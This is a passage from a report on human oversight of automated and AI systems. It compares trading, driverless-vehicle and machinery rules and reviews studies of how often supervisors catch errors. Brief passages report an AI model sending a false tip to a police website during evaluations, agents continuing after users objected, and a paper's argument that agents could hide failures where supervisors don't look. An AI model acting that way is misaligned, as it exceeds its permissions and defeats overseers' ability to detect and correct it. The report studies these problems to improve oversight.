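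The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. Parallel rules for trading venues, published on EUR-Lex, state that alerts must be as close to instantaneous as technically possible to be effective. The five-second limit applies only to the software. Staff must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must act "as soon as possible", though a recital allows for reasonable efficiency and expense. If an alert appears after four seconds and staff react after ten minutes, the firm has met the five-second limit, but whether staff reacted soon enough is open to argument.

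Firms also need what the European Commission calls "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. They must be able to trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client, so that staff can cancel orders selectively. Compliance staff must always have access to the function or be able to reach someone who does. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, and a sudden stop can disrupt the market, so firms must also plan how to shut an algorithm down without disruption and how to manage the orders and positions it leaves behind.

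Much of the protection works even if nobody is watching. Automatic controls block orders with an abnormal price, value or size before they reach the market. A throttle counts how many times a strategy has repeated itself and, after a set number, disables the system until a designated member of staff turns it back on. By the do-nothing test, the throttle turns an on-the-loop system into an in-the-loop one once it trips, because no more orders go out unless a person acts. It is probably the most useful idea here for other fields, since it caps the damage while a supervisor is distracted.

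The staffing rules are less exact. A firm needs "a sufficient number" of people who understand its systems and strategies, the monitoring and the law, but it decides what skills they need and how many are enough. It must keep their training current and evaluate their skills regularly.

The firm assesses its algorithms, governance and continuity plans once a year. Risk management writes a validation report, internal audit checks it where the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it. The firm must then remedy any deficiencies. The assessment includes stress tests of the algorithms, the kill function and the monitoring at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. A firm could use these tests to see how its staff cope, but it does not have to measure what share of faults they notice.

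### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. This resulted in over 4 million trades, and Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the loss to a software update. A technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that routed orders. On the eighth, a setting meant to activate the new code activated a long-abandoned function instead. That function could no longer register that an order was complete, so it kept sending more.

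From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that identified an error in the router. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that had a $2 million limit, but their monitoring screen made it hard to interpret. The screen raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also lagged when volumes were high, which made its reports inaccurate that morning. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they had come from.

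Knight's staff noticed the problem, but the firm had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the abandoned function on those too. The SEC concluded that technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

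A throttle of the kind the EU now requires would probably have cut the Knight episode short, and order tracing would have helped staff find the source. A kill function alone would have helped less, because it cancels orders that are still waiting. Knight's router was filling orders and producing new ones, so someone also had to switch it off.

Knight had reviewed its controls the year before and concluded that they satisfied the US market access rule. According to the SEC, the review largely listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that the monitoring screen could not block orders. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, rather than that its controls complied, as required. The SEC counted this as a violation even though it was unintentional.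 Anyone who declares a supervisor as a control could repeat the review's mistake by recording that the person and the screen exist without working through a failure they are supposed to stop.

### Financial regulators on the limits of approval

AI agents have led financial regulators to ask again how much a person should approve. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May 2026 that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, thought it more important to retain overall accountability. A month later, in *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that expecting a person to approve everything agents do is "unlikely to be realistic". She was mostly talking about the future, since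 trading firms still used autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research. She said finance may need "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks", but did not claim that on-the-loop supervision would replace that approval.

The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, suggests that a human approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as a health insurance claim. It describes on-the-loop oversight as intervention "periodically or only where necessary". Its example is a chatbot that handles routine enquiries and alerts a human agent when it detects frustration or reaches the limits of its capability. This works only for problems the software can detect, so a customer who politely accepts a wrong answer triggers no alert.

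The draft also recommends that the people who designed a system should not monitor it after deployment, and that firms investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported that the final guidance, published on 15 October, calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The guidance is not binding, and it is compatible with Breeden's remark because a firm can require approval for only a few dangerous actions.

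Some risks lie outside any one supervisor's view. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that autonomous AI could amplify market volatility, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee had considered the effects of many agents responding to similar information or interacting across institutions. Each firm's supervisor might see an agent selling within its limits and have no reason to intervene, while the combined selling drives prices down. Breeden had already raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading.

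### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in operating areas that the authorities have approved. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely deactivate it and authorise certain manoeuvres. The Act requires the vehicle to be able to drive in its area without permanent monitoring by the supervisor.

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks a driverless vehicle's lane and the only way past it crosses a solid line. The vehicle may not break a traffic rule on its own, so it must enter what the Act calls a minimal-risk condition, which means stopping with its hazard lights on in the safest place it can reach. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor enough data to assess it. If the supervisor does nothing, the vehicle stays where it is, so for this decision the person is in the loop. Even with the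 supervisor's permission, the vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone.

During ordinary driving, the supervisor is on the loop and can deactivate the vehicle at any time, which also brings it to a minimal-risk condition. The supervisor's main duties begin when the vehicle sends a signal. The supervisor must assess a proposed manoeuvre, deactivate the driving function when the vehicle indicates the need, respond to reports about its technical state, and contact the passengers after it has put itself into a minimal-risk condition.

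The vehicle therefore has to notice most problems itself. It must detect when it is reaching the limits of what it can handle, report faults immediately, and alert the supervisor early enough for them to respond. The Act does not specify how many seconds this requires. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must stop safely without help. A supervisor falling asleep while the link is working does not trigger this stop, so the vehicle keeps driving until it needs a decision.

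An ordinance of 2022 requires the supervisor to have an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering, as well as training from the manufacturer and a driving licence for the class of vehicle. These requirements are strict for a job that consists largely of answering requests, although the requests are the cases that the vehicle could not resolve. The rules set no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor.

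### Waymo's staff answer requests

Waymo, the American driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, shows how few people such an arrangement can need. In February 2026 it told US senator Ed Markey that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any one time for some 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. Nobody can watch that many cars, and the staff instead answer questions the cars send them. According to Waymo's 2024 description of the service, a car in an ambiguous situation can ask, for example, which lane is closed, but it remains in control and does not have to follow the answer.

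A staffing ratio based on requests holds only while requests arrive at their usual rate. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights failed. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked staff for confirmation first. The company said that a spike in these requests led to delays, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Stopping to wait is often safe for one car, but less safe when many cars stop at the same junctions.

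The opposite problem arises when a car makes a mistake and sends no request. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars were still running on city streets a week later. Fortune reported these events in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), along with the company's statement that nobody was hurt. If a car's software mistakes a closed road for an open one, it will not request help because of it. Catching that error requires a person who monitors the car independently, or an alert that does not rely on the car's own judgment, such as one that compares its position with a list of closures.

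The same article reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A fleet can evidently have a good safety record without anyone watching each car. But the figure reflects the cars and their support together, and the driving software probably accounts for most of the reduction. The figure would therefore be weak evidence for a declaration that remote staff catch the software's errors.

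### Machines that must not run without supervision

The EU's Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027. It covers autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless forklifts or farm robots, that can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement. It defines the supervisory function as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and can send the machine limited orders.

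The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These orders must be possible only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device such as a camera, and when the machine's protective devices are working. This prevents a supervisor from restarting a machine when they cannot see whether someone is standing in front of it.

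The manufacturer must supply information that gives the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position. The machine must also warn of present and impending dangerous situations that need intervention. How far in advance it must warn depends on the machine, and the Regulation sets no figure.

Where a machine needs a supervisory function, it must not be able to operate while that function is inactive. A failed connection or a switched-off supervisor's terminal will therefore stop the machine. The rule does not guarantee that a person is paying attention, since the terminal can be active with nobody at it.

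In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which already included cars. Article 14 does not apply directly to AI that is high-risk only because it is a safety component of a Section B product. Instead, the EU has to bring the AI Act's requirements into the legislation for that product. The maker of a driverless forklift therefore starts from the supervisory function in the Machinery Regulation. But if an AI system is high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as the safety of a water supply, Article 14 should still apply even when the system runs inside a machine.

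### The regimes side by side

| | EU algorithmic trading | German driverless vehicles | EU autonomous mobile machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must notice | The trader and an independent risk function, helped by alerts | Mainly the vehicle, which signals the supervisor | The supervisor, from the machine's information and warnings |
| How fast | Alert within five seconds; human action as soon as possible | Signal early enough for a response; deactivation immediately once the vehicle indicates the need | Warning of present and impending danger; no figure |
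| With what power | Cancel all unexecuted orders; shut down the algorithm | Deactivate the vehicle; release or refuse a proposed manoeuvre | Stop, start, or move to a safe position and state |
| What happens without the person | Trading continues until an automatic limit blocks it | The vehicle drives on, but stops if it needs a decision or loses the link | The machine cannot run if the supervisory function is inactive |
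| With what proof | Yearly validation report, internal audit and stress tests | Approval of the vehicle and its operating area; stored data on interventions and faults | The manufacturer's risk assessment and technical documentation |

The trading rules rely most heavily on people to notice faults, and only they require a second, independent observer. Markets can move against a firm in ways its algorithm cannot detect as a mistake, so relying on the algorithm to report its own problems would miss too many of them. A vehicle or forklift can usually stop when uncertainty is high, which lets legislators rely more on the machine. The German approach is a poor model for a system that has no safe state, or that typically fails by being wrong without signalling any uncertainty.

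All three sets of rules are much stricter about equipment than about human performance. They specify alerts, stop functions and, in two cases, training or qualifications, but none sets a minimum share of faults that supervisors must catch or a maximum reaction time. A firm with a fast alert, a working kill function and well-trained staff can pass its yearly trading assessment even if those staff have never faced a realistic failure.

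## How well people notice and correct a system's errors

Supervisors miss many of the errors they are supposed to catch. How many they miss depends on the kind of error and on what else they have to do at the time. Most of the recent evidence comes from studies in which people review a recommendation or a finished piece of work and accept or reject it. Other studies ask people to watch a system that is already acting, as an on-the-loop supervisor does. A success rate from a review task is a weak basis for declaring live supervision as a control, because reviewers know when to look and live supervisors have to work that out.

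### Watching a machine that is usually right

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, published by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993, reports the best-known experiment on how people monitor automation. Participants flew a simple simulated aircraft in half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine malfunctions, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. Participants caught about 33% of the missed malfunctions when the system's reliability was constant, and about 82% when its reliability rose and fell every ten minutes.

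In a second experiment, participants watched only the engine gauges, and they caught nearly every failure however steady the automation was. This suggests that people can monitor a gauge but tend to stop when a machine has been handling it steadily and something else needs their attention.

The two experiments involved only 40 people, and even the more reliable automation missed about two malfunctions every ten minutes, so participants were regularly reminded that it was fallible. A supervisor whose system fails twice a year gets no such regular reminders, and rare errors are also harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

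In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. But an operator who seldom intervenes loses skill through lack of practice, and in an emergency will also know less about the plant's current state than someone who has been running it by hand. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep watching for long when very little happens, and concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect rare abnormalities. That leaves open who will notice if the alarm fails. She also argued that the most successful automation, which needs the fewest interventions, may need the most investment in operator training.

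Later research has mostly supported these claims. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention. It affects experts too, and simple practice does not prevent it. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. They were most likely to cope worse when the automation selected actions rather than only analysing information, and on-the-loop systems select actions by definition.

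### Reviewing recommendations

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on oversight, with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues described it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Participants made hiring or lending choices with advice from an AI system that either discriminated by gender or was programmed to be fair.

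The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Participants made less biased choices with the fair system, but their own prejudices still affected those choices. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the system's advice.

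These participants were in the loop, making decisions in an experiment, so the result does not directly measure how well people supervise a live system. Watching seems unlikely to work better, though. Discrimination often shows up only as a pattern across many cases, and someone who looks at one applicant at a time may see nothing wrong with any single recommendation.

Checking every case can also be impractical. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses. The researchers did not measure how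 many grading errors participants caught with each approach.

### Checking an agent's finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, the most detailed recent experiment, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning that the code was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. To succeed in a task with a silent defect, participants had to notice the defect and fix it.

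They managed this in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. Success varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends as much on the chosen defects as on the people. Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to review its own code. But they ran a targeted test whose result could expose the defect in only 35 cases. They recognised the defect in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways. In one task, the agent had failed to subtract refunds from a running bill. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show the fault, but a single test with a charge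 and an equal refund would.

Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained. A supervisor's assurance that a shift went well is therefore weak evidence that it did.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Success on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants recognised more of the defects in the second half, although they did not check more often. The feedback probably helped, but practice may explain part of the gain. Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

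The conditions were favourable. The tasks were short, and two thirds of them contained a fault. Participants also had to submit each solution themselves, so nothing took effect while they were looking elsewhere.

Better displays have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of an agent that uses a web browser to answer questions. They first compared three ways of summarising its work with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was tested on different questions, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. Across the study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process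 had looked reasonable.

The researchers then built the list into a full interface and compared it with the original display, using 12 new participants and a balanced set of questions. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, which is not a meaningful difference in a study this small. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the small gain came entirely from no longer rejecting correct answers. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but they were also more confident when they missed an error, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Anyone who tested the interface only by asking users how confident they felt would have counted this as an improvement.

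### Watching an agent while it acts

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closer to on-the-loop supervision. "Dark patterns" are manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share your data. In the study, 22 people completed eight tasks alone on websites containing dark patterns. Before or after that, they watched recordings of OpenAI's web agent, Operator, doing eight other tasks. Viewers could pause a recording or skip it to reject what the agent was doing. Letting it play counted as approval, so this part of the experiment passes the do-nothing test for on-the-loop oversight.

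Averaged across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when overseeing the agent. It would be wrong to credit the supervisors with the whole difference. In an earlier test with no supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 designs by itself and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Those five are a better test of what the people added:

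| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of data | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage rests on roughly 11 people, so the smaller differences could be chance. Still, it is plausible that a pause at the right moment helps when the problem is on the screen, and helps much less when the relevant information is hidden or when people consider the demand normal. In the study, supervisors' attention also narrowed to the path the agent had chosen, which made them less aware of the manipulation around it. Because they were watching recordings made with fictional data, missing an error had no consequences for them.

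The figures are lower in real laboratory work. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of AI agents on three X-ray experiments detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the specialist agents introduced. The study classifies each error by who caught it, so the total presumably excludes errors that everyone missed, and the person's true share may have been even lower.

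The person is still needed, because the agents usually diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. In one case the person noticed that the software had fitted curves to data with no valid peaks. A supervisor who detects a small share of errors overall may still be the only protection against one kind of error, and can reasonably be declared as a control for that kind only.

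People intervene most readily when something visibly goes wrong. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that users often stepped in when an agent got stuck in a loop or ignored a stated requirement such as a price limit. Some took over before anything went wrong if similar tasks had failed before. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen (2026) concluded that maximising human involvement is not enough by itself, and that supervision has to highlight the moments when intervention matters and help people recognise them while they can still act.

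### Supervision in everyday use

Experienced users of AI agents tend to move from in-the-loop to on-the-loop oversight of their own accord. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent Claude Code, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%. As users gain experience, they also approve fewer actions individually. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

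Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and intervene when needed. That may be right, but an intervention rate of 9% cannot show whether supervision works. That rate would be excellent if the agent went wrong in 10% of turns and poor if it went wrong in 30%. Some interruptions will have added an instruction rather than corrected a mistake. People who stay with a product for hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who give up.

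In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they adjusted how closely they supervised agents based on the task's complexity and perceived risk, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Several did not always read the agent's displayed reasoning, because there was too much of it. Adjusting supervision to risk is sensible if people judge the risk correctly, but an error with no visible signs gives them no reason to look more closely.

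Boredom also becomes a problem over months. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations. The tutors called the reviews tiring and tedious, and one eventually no longer wanted to read the conversations. In the ninth week, the researchers added six features to the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and a page for sharing interesting cases gave them a sense of community. The study did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so it provides evidence about motivation and only indirect evidence about detection.

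A supervisor who notices an error may still be unable to stop it, so showing that supervisors notice errors doesn't show that they prevent harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 failures involving AI agents. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful opportunity to stop it before it took effect. In another 42, an intervention or handover failed, and in 25 of those the agent carried on or escalated after the user had objected. A collection of failures can't give a success rate, because it leaves out the errors that people corrected in time.

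### Two failures outside the laboratory

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, was looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the collision.

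The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate measures against complacency as a contributing factor. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had cameras facing the driver but rarely checked the recordings.

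The supervisor sat in the vehicle with a clear view, a working brake and full authority to use it. The control still failed, because the company depended on one person's continuous attention and did little to check for it. One crash can't show how often safety drivers succeed, but it does show that equipment and authority are not enough.

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October. The tip had been marked as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. Anthropic disclosed it among a number of unintended actions its models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Whatever supervision covered the run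 did not stop the tip from reaching the police. If a model's developer can take that long to notice an action, an ordinary deployer should not assume that reading the logs will reveal such actions quickly.

### The case against relying on supervisors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that people cannot do what most of them require. In his view, these policies do harm because they make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift the blame for errors to the people using them. He proposed that government agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works before relying on it.

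Much of Green's evidence concerns people who receive advice from an algorithm, such as judges who see a risk score. The argument about the burden of proof also applies to live supervision, perhaps more strongly, because a supervisor must first notice that there is something to judge.

Mitchell and colleagues add that "oversight degrades the overseer," because people who delegate work to an agent get less practice in the judgment they need to check it. If the developer trains the system on their approvals, a tired supervisor's quick "yes" counts as a success, and the system may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. An agent that can predict what its supervisor won't inspect could also hide failures there.

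The loop described in this position paper is a possibility, not a measured effect. Its evidence for lost skill includes users' own reports and a study of brain activity in people writing essays, a very different task from supervising a plant or a vehicle. Bainbridge's argument and the experiments on automation are better grounds for expecting such a decline, but none of the studies described here followed the same supervisors for years and measured their detection rate.

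Recent data are mixed on whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Claude Code users change how they supervise as they gain experience, but in the coding experiment, people who often delegated work to agents were no better at catching silent defects. Being familiar with agents seems to be different from being good at finding their errors. Mitchell and colleagues argue against the comparison with search engines because a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to follow as they happen.

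Defenders of oversight reply that it fails mainly where organisations have set it up badly. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists four components of oversight: adequate knowledge, sufficient observation, meaningful control and timely intervention. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) is similarly critical of current practice, but recommends sufficient time, training, support and a clear interface, and warns against assuming that operators have the authority to decide. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that supervisors may rely too much on a system or lack the time and knowledge to challenge it, but still find the extra safeguard preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view.

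The experiments support this reply to different degrees.

**Training** that includes system failures has the best evidence. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although not completely. The improvement after feedback in the coding experiment is consistent with this. There is much less evidence for courses that only tell supervisors about automation bias.

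The effect of **time** on finding errors is harder to judge. Participants in the coding experiment spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so the figures don't prove that participants would have found more defects with a longer review.

A supervisor needs the authority to stop a system in order to correct it, but authority is not enough. The safety driver in Tempe had that authority and still did not prevent the crash. None of these studies isolates the effect of authority on error detection.

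Interface changes can make people faster without making them more accurate, or more confident without good reason. The most promising result came from the study with pre-selected settings and trick questions, in which the agent stopped at the point of danger. This only helps when the agent detects the danger, so it does not help with errors the agent cannot detect.

This evidence supports the sceptics where an organisation has merely assigned someone to supervise the system. Good conditions can raise the detection rate considerably, as the sceptics' opponents argue, perhaps from a quarter to a half, but even half is a poor rate for dangerous errors.

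### What success rate a declaration may assume

No study gives a figure that an organisation can copy into its declaration. The organisation first has to decide what it expects of the supervisor. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the task of taking over when a system fails or reaches its limits from that of detecting inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override it. They regard detection as more demanding. The German technical supervisor mostly takes over after the vehicle sends a request, whereas the Uber safety driver had to detect the error unaided.

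The table gives cautious starting points for planning until the organisation has tested its own supervisors. They are judgments based on small studies. In several of those studies, people reviewed finished work, so the results probably overstate how well people supervise a live system.

| What the supervisor faces | Share of errors to assume caught | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible error with no alert, alongside other duties | A third at most | The 1993 experiment with steady automation; the first half of the study by Dissanayake and colleagues |
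| A plausible error with no alert, as the only duty, with relevant skills and feedback on earlier misses | Half at most | The second half of the same study; Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
| A plain fault on a display, as the only duty and in short sessions | Most, if a local test confirms it | The second experiment of 1993 |
| A problem that the system itself raises | No general figure; results ran from 25% to 82% | *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* |
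| Discrimination that shows only across many decisions | None from looking at single decisions | The Joint Research Centre's experiment |

These studies therefore don't support a declaration that relies on its supervisor catching 90% of plausible, unflagged errors. The organisation would have to show that its own supervisors are exceptional, or reduce how much it relies on them to catch errors.

The share of errors that supervisors keep from causing harm is the share they notice, multiplied by the chance that they then respond correctly and the chance that the response comes in time. In the coding experiment, people who recognised a defect through a targeted test fixed it in 26 of 30 cases, or 87%. If supervisors noticed 50% of errors, corrected those at the same rate, and made 90% of the corrections in time, they would prevent harm from about 39% of errors.

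Errors that are hard for one supervisor to catch tend to be hard for a second, as the range from 8% to 75% in the coding tasks suggests. This limits how much a second supervisor helps. Two people who each caught 39% of errors independently would together catch about 63%, but on the hardest task a pair would have caught only about 15%, even working separately. A second person adds most when they have different information or look for a different kind of fault, like the scientist who checked whether the agents' results were physically possible.

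## Designing supervision that can act in time

Even a correct intervention cannot prevent damage that has already happened, and an organisation can settle much of the timing before its system goes live. The design team first lists the ways the system could cause harm, then compares how fast people can respond with how fast the harm arrives. It then chooses measures that fit those speeds, sets the alerts and staffing, and finally defines how a supervisor can correct or stop the system. The figures in this section are for an invented water utility.

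### The example: disinfectant in a water network

The utility treats drinking water at 40 stations. At each station, an AI system adjusts the dose of disinfectant every five minutes. Too little disinfectant leaves germs in the water, and too much can make people ill. The software company that built the system is the provider, and the utility is the deployer. The system is high-risk because it is a safety component of the water supply.

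Together, the 40 stations make 11,520 adjustments a day, or one every 7.5 seconds. One adjustment in 20,000 is harmful, meaning that the water would hurt people if it reached them. That is about 0.58 harmful adjustments a day, or 210 a year. The time to harm, which is the time between a wrong action and the damage it causes, is 90 minutes because water takes that long to travel from a station to its first customers. A valve just before the first customers can hold the water back.

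The doses take effect unless someone intervenes, so the control room supervisors are on the loop. Putting them in the loop would mean approving 11,520 adjustments a day. At 30 seconds each, that would take 96 staff hours, or twelve people working eight-hour shifts without a break. The constant requests would also encourage supervisors to approve adjustments without reading them. The GDPR does not require approval here, because a dose is not a decision about an individual, but under Article 14 of the AI Act the provider still has to show that a supervisor can prevent the harm in time.

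### A draft European standard

A draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, covers this kind of design work. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the draft, it is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

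The contents list is free, but the full text costs at least €105.20 in Germany. The headings show which subjects the draft covers and give no hint of how strict it is. Under risk management they are:

- identification of risk scenarios;
- reaction timeframe;
- selection and documentation of measures;
- technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention;
- overload and conflict;
- review of oversight assignments.

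The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Its other headings cover measures the provider leaves to the deployer, testing for automation bias, and the functions a supervisor needs to intervene.

Human oversight now has its own part of the series, Part 3, which does not yet give a presumption of conformity. Part 3 is the part to follow for oversight, although Part 1 was expected to cover it according to AESIA's guide and the May 2026 draft of CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

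The draft could become final with few changes. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, decided to let AI standards skip the last formal vote if the enquiry goes well, in which case comments would be held over for the next version. If the shortcut applies to Part 3, its mistakes may remain in the first edition. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how these standards are developed.

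### List the risk scenarios

A useful scenario describes how a particular fault leads to a particular injury and how long that takes. "The AI makes a mistake" is too vague to design against. The draft on risk management treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so each scenario needs an estimate of both.

The water utility might write down four:

- A sensor fails and the system sets one badly wrong dose. Customers drink the water after 90 minutes.
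- The system slowly comes to prefer doses that are slightly too high. Each one is within limits, and harm takes months.
- A storm changes the river water in a way the system has never met. Several stations may go wrong together, again with 90 minutes to harm.
- The system starts a pump while a technician has the pipe open. The chemical sprays out within seconds.

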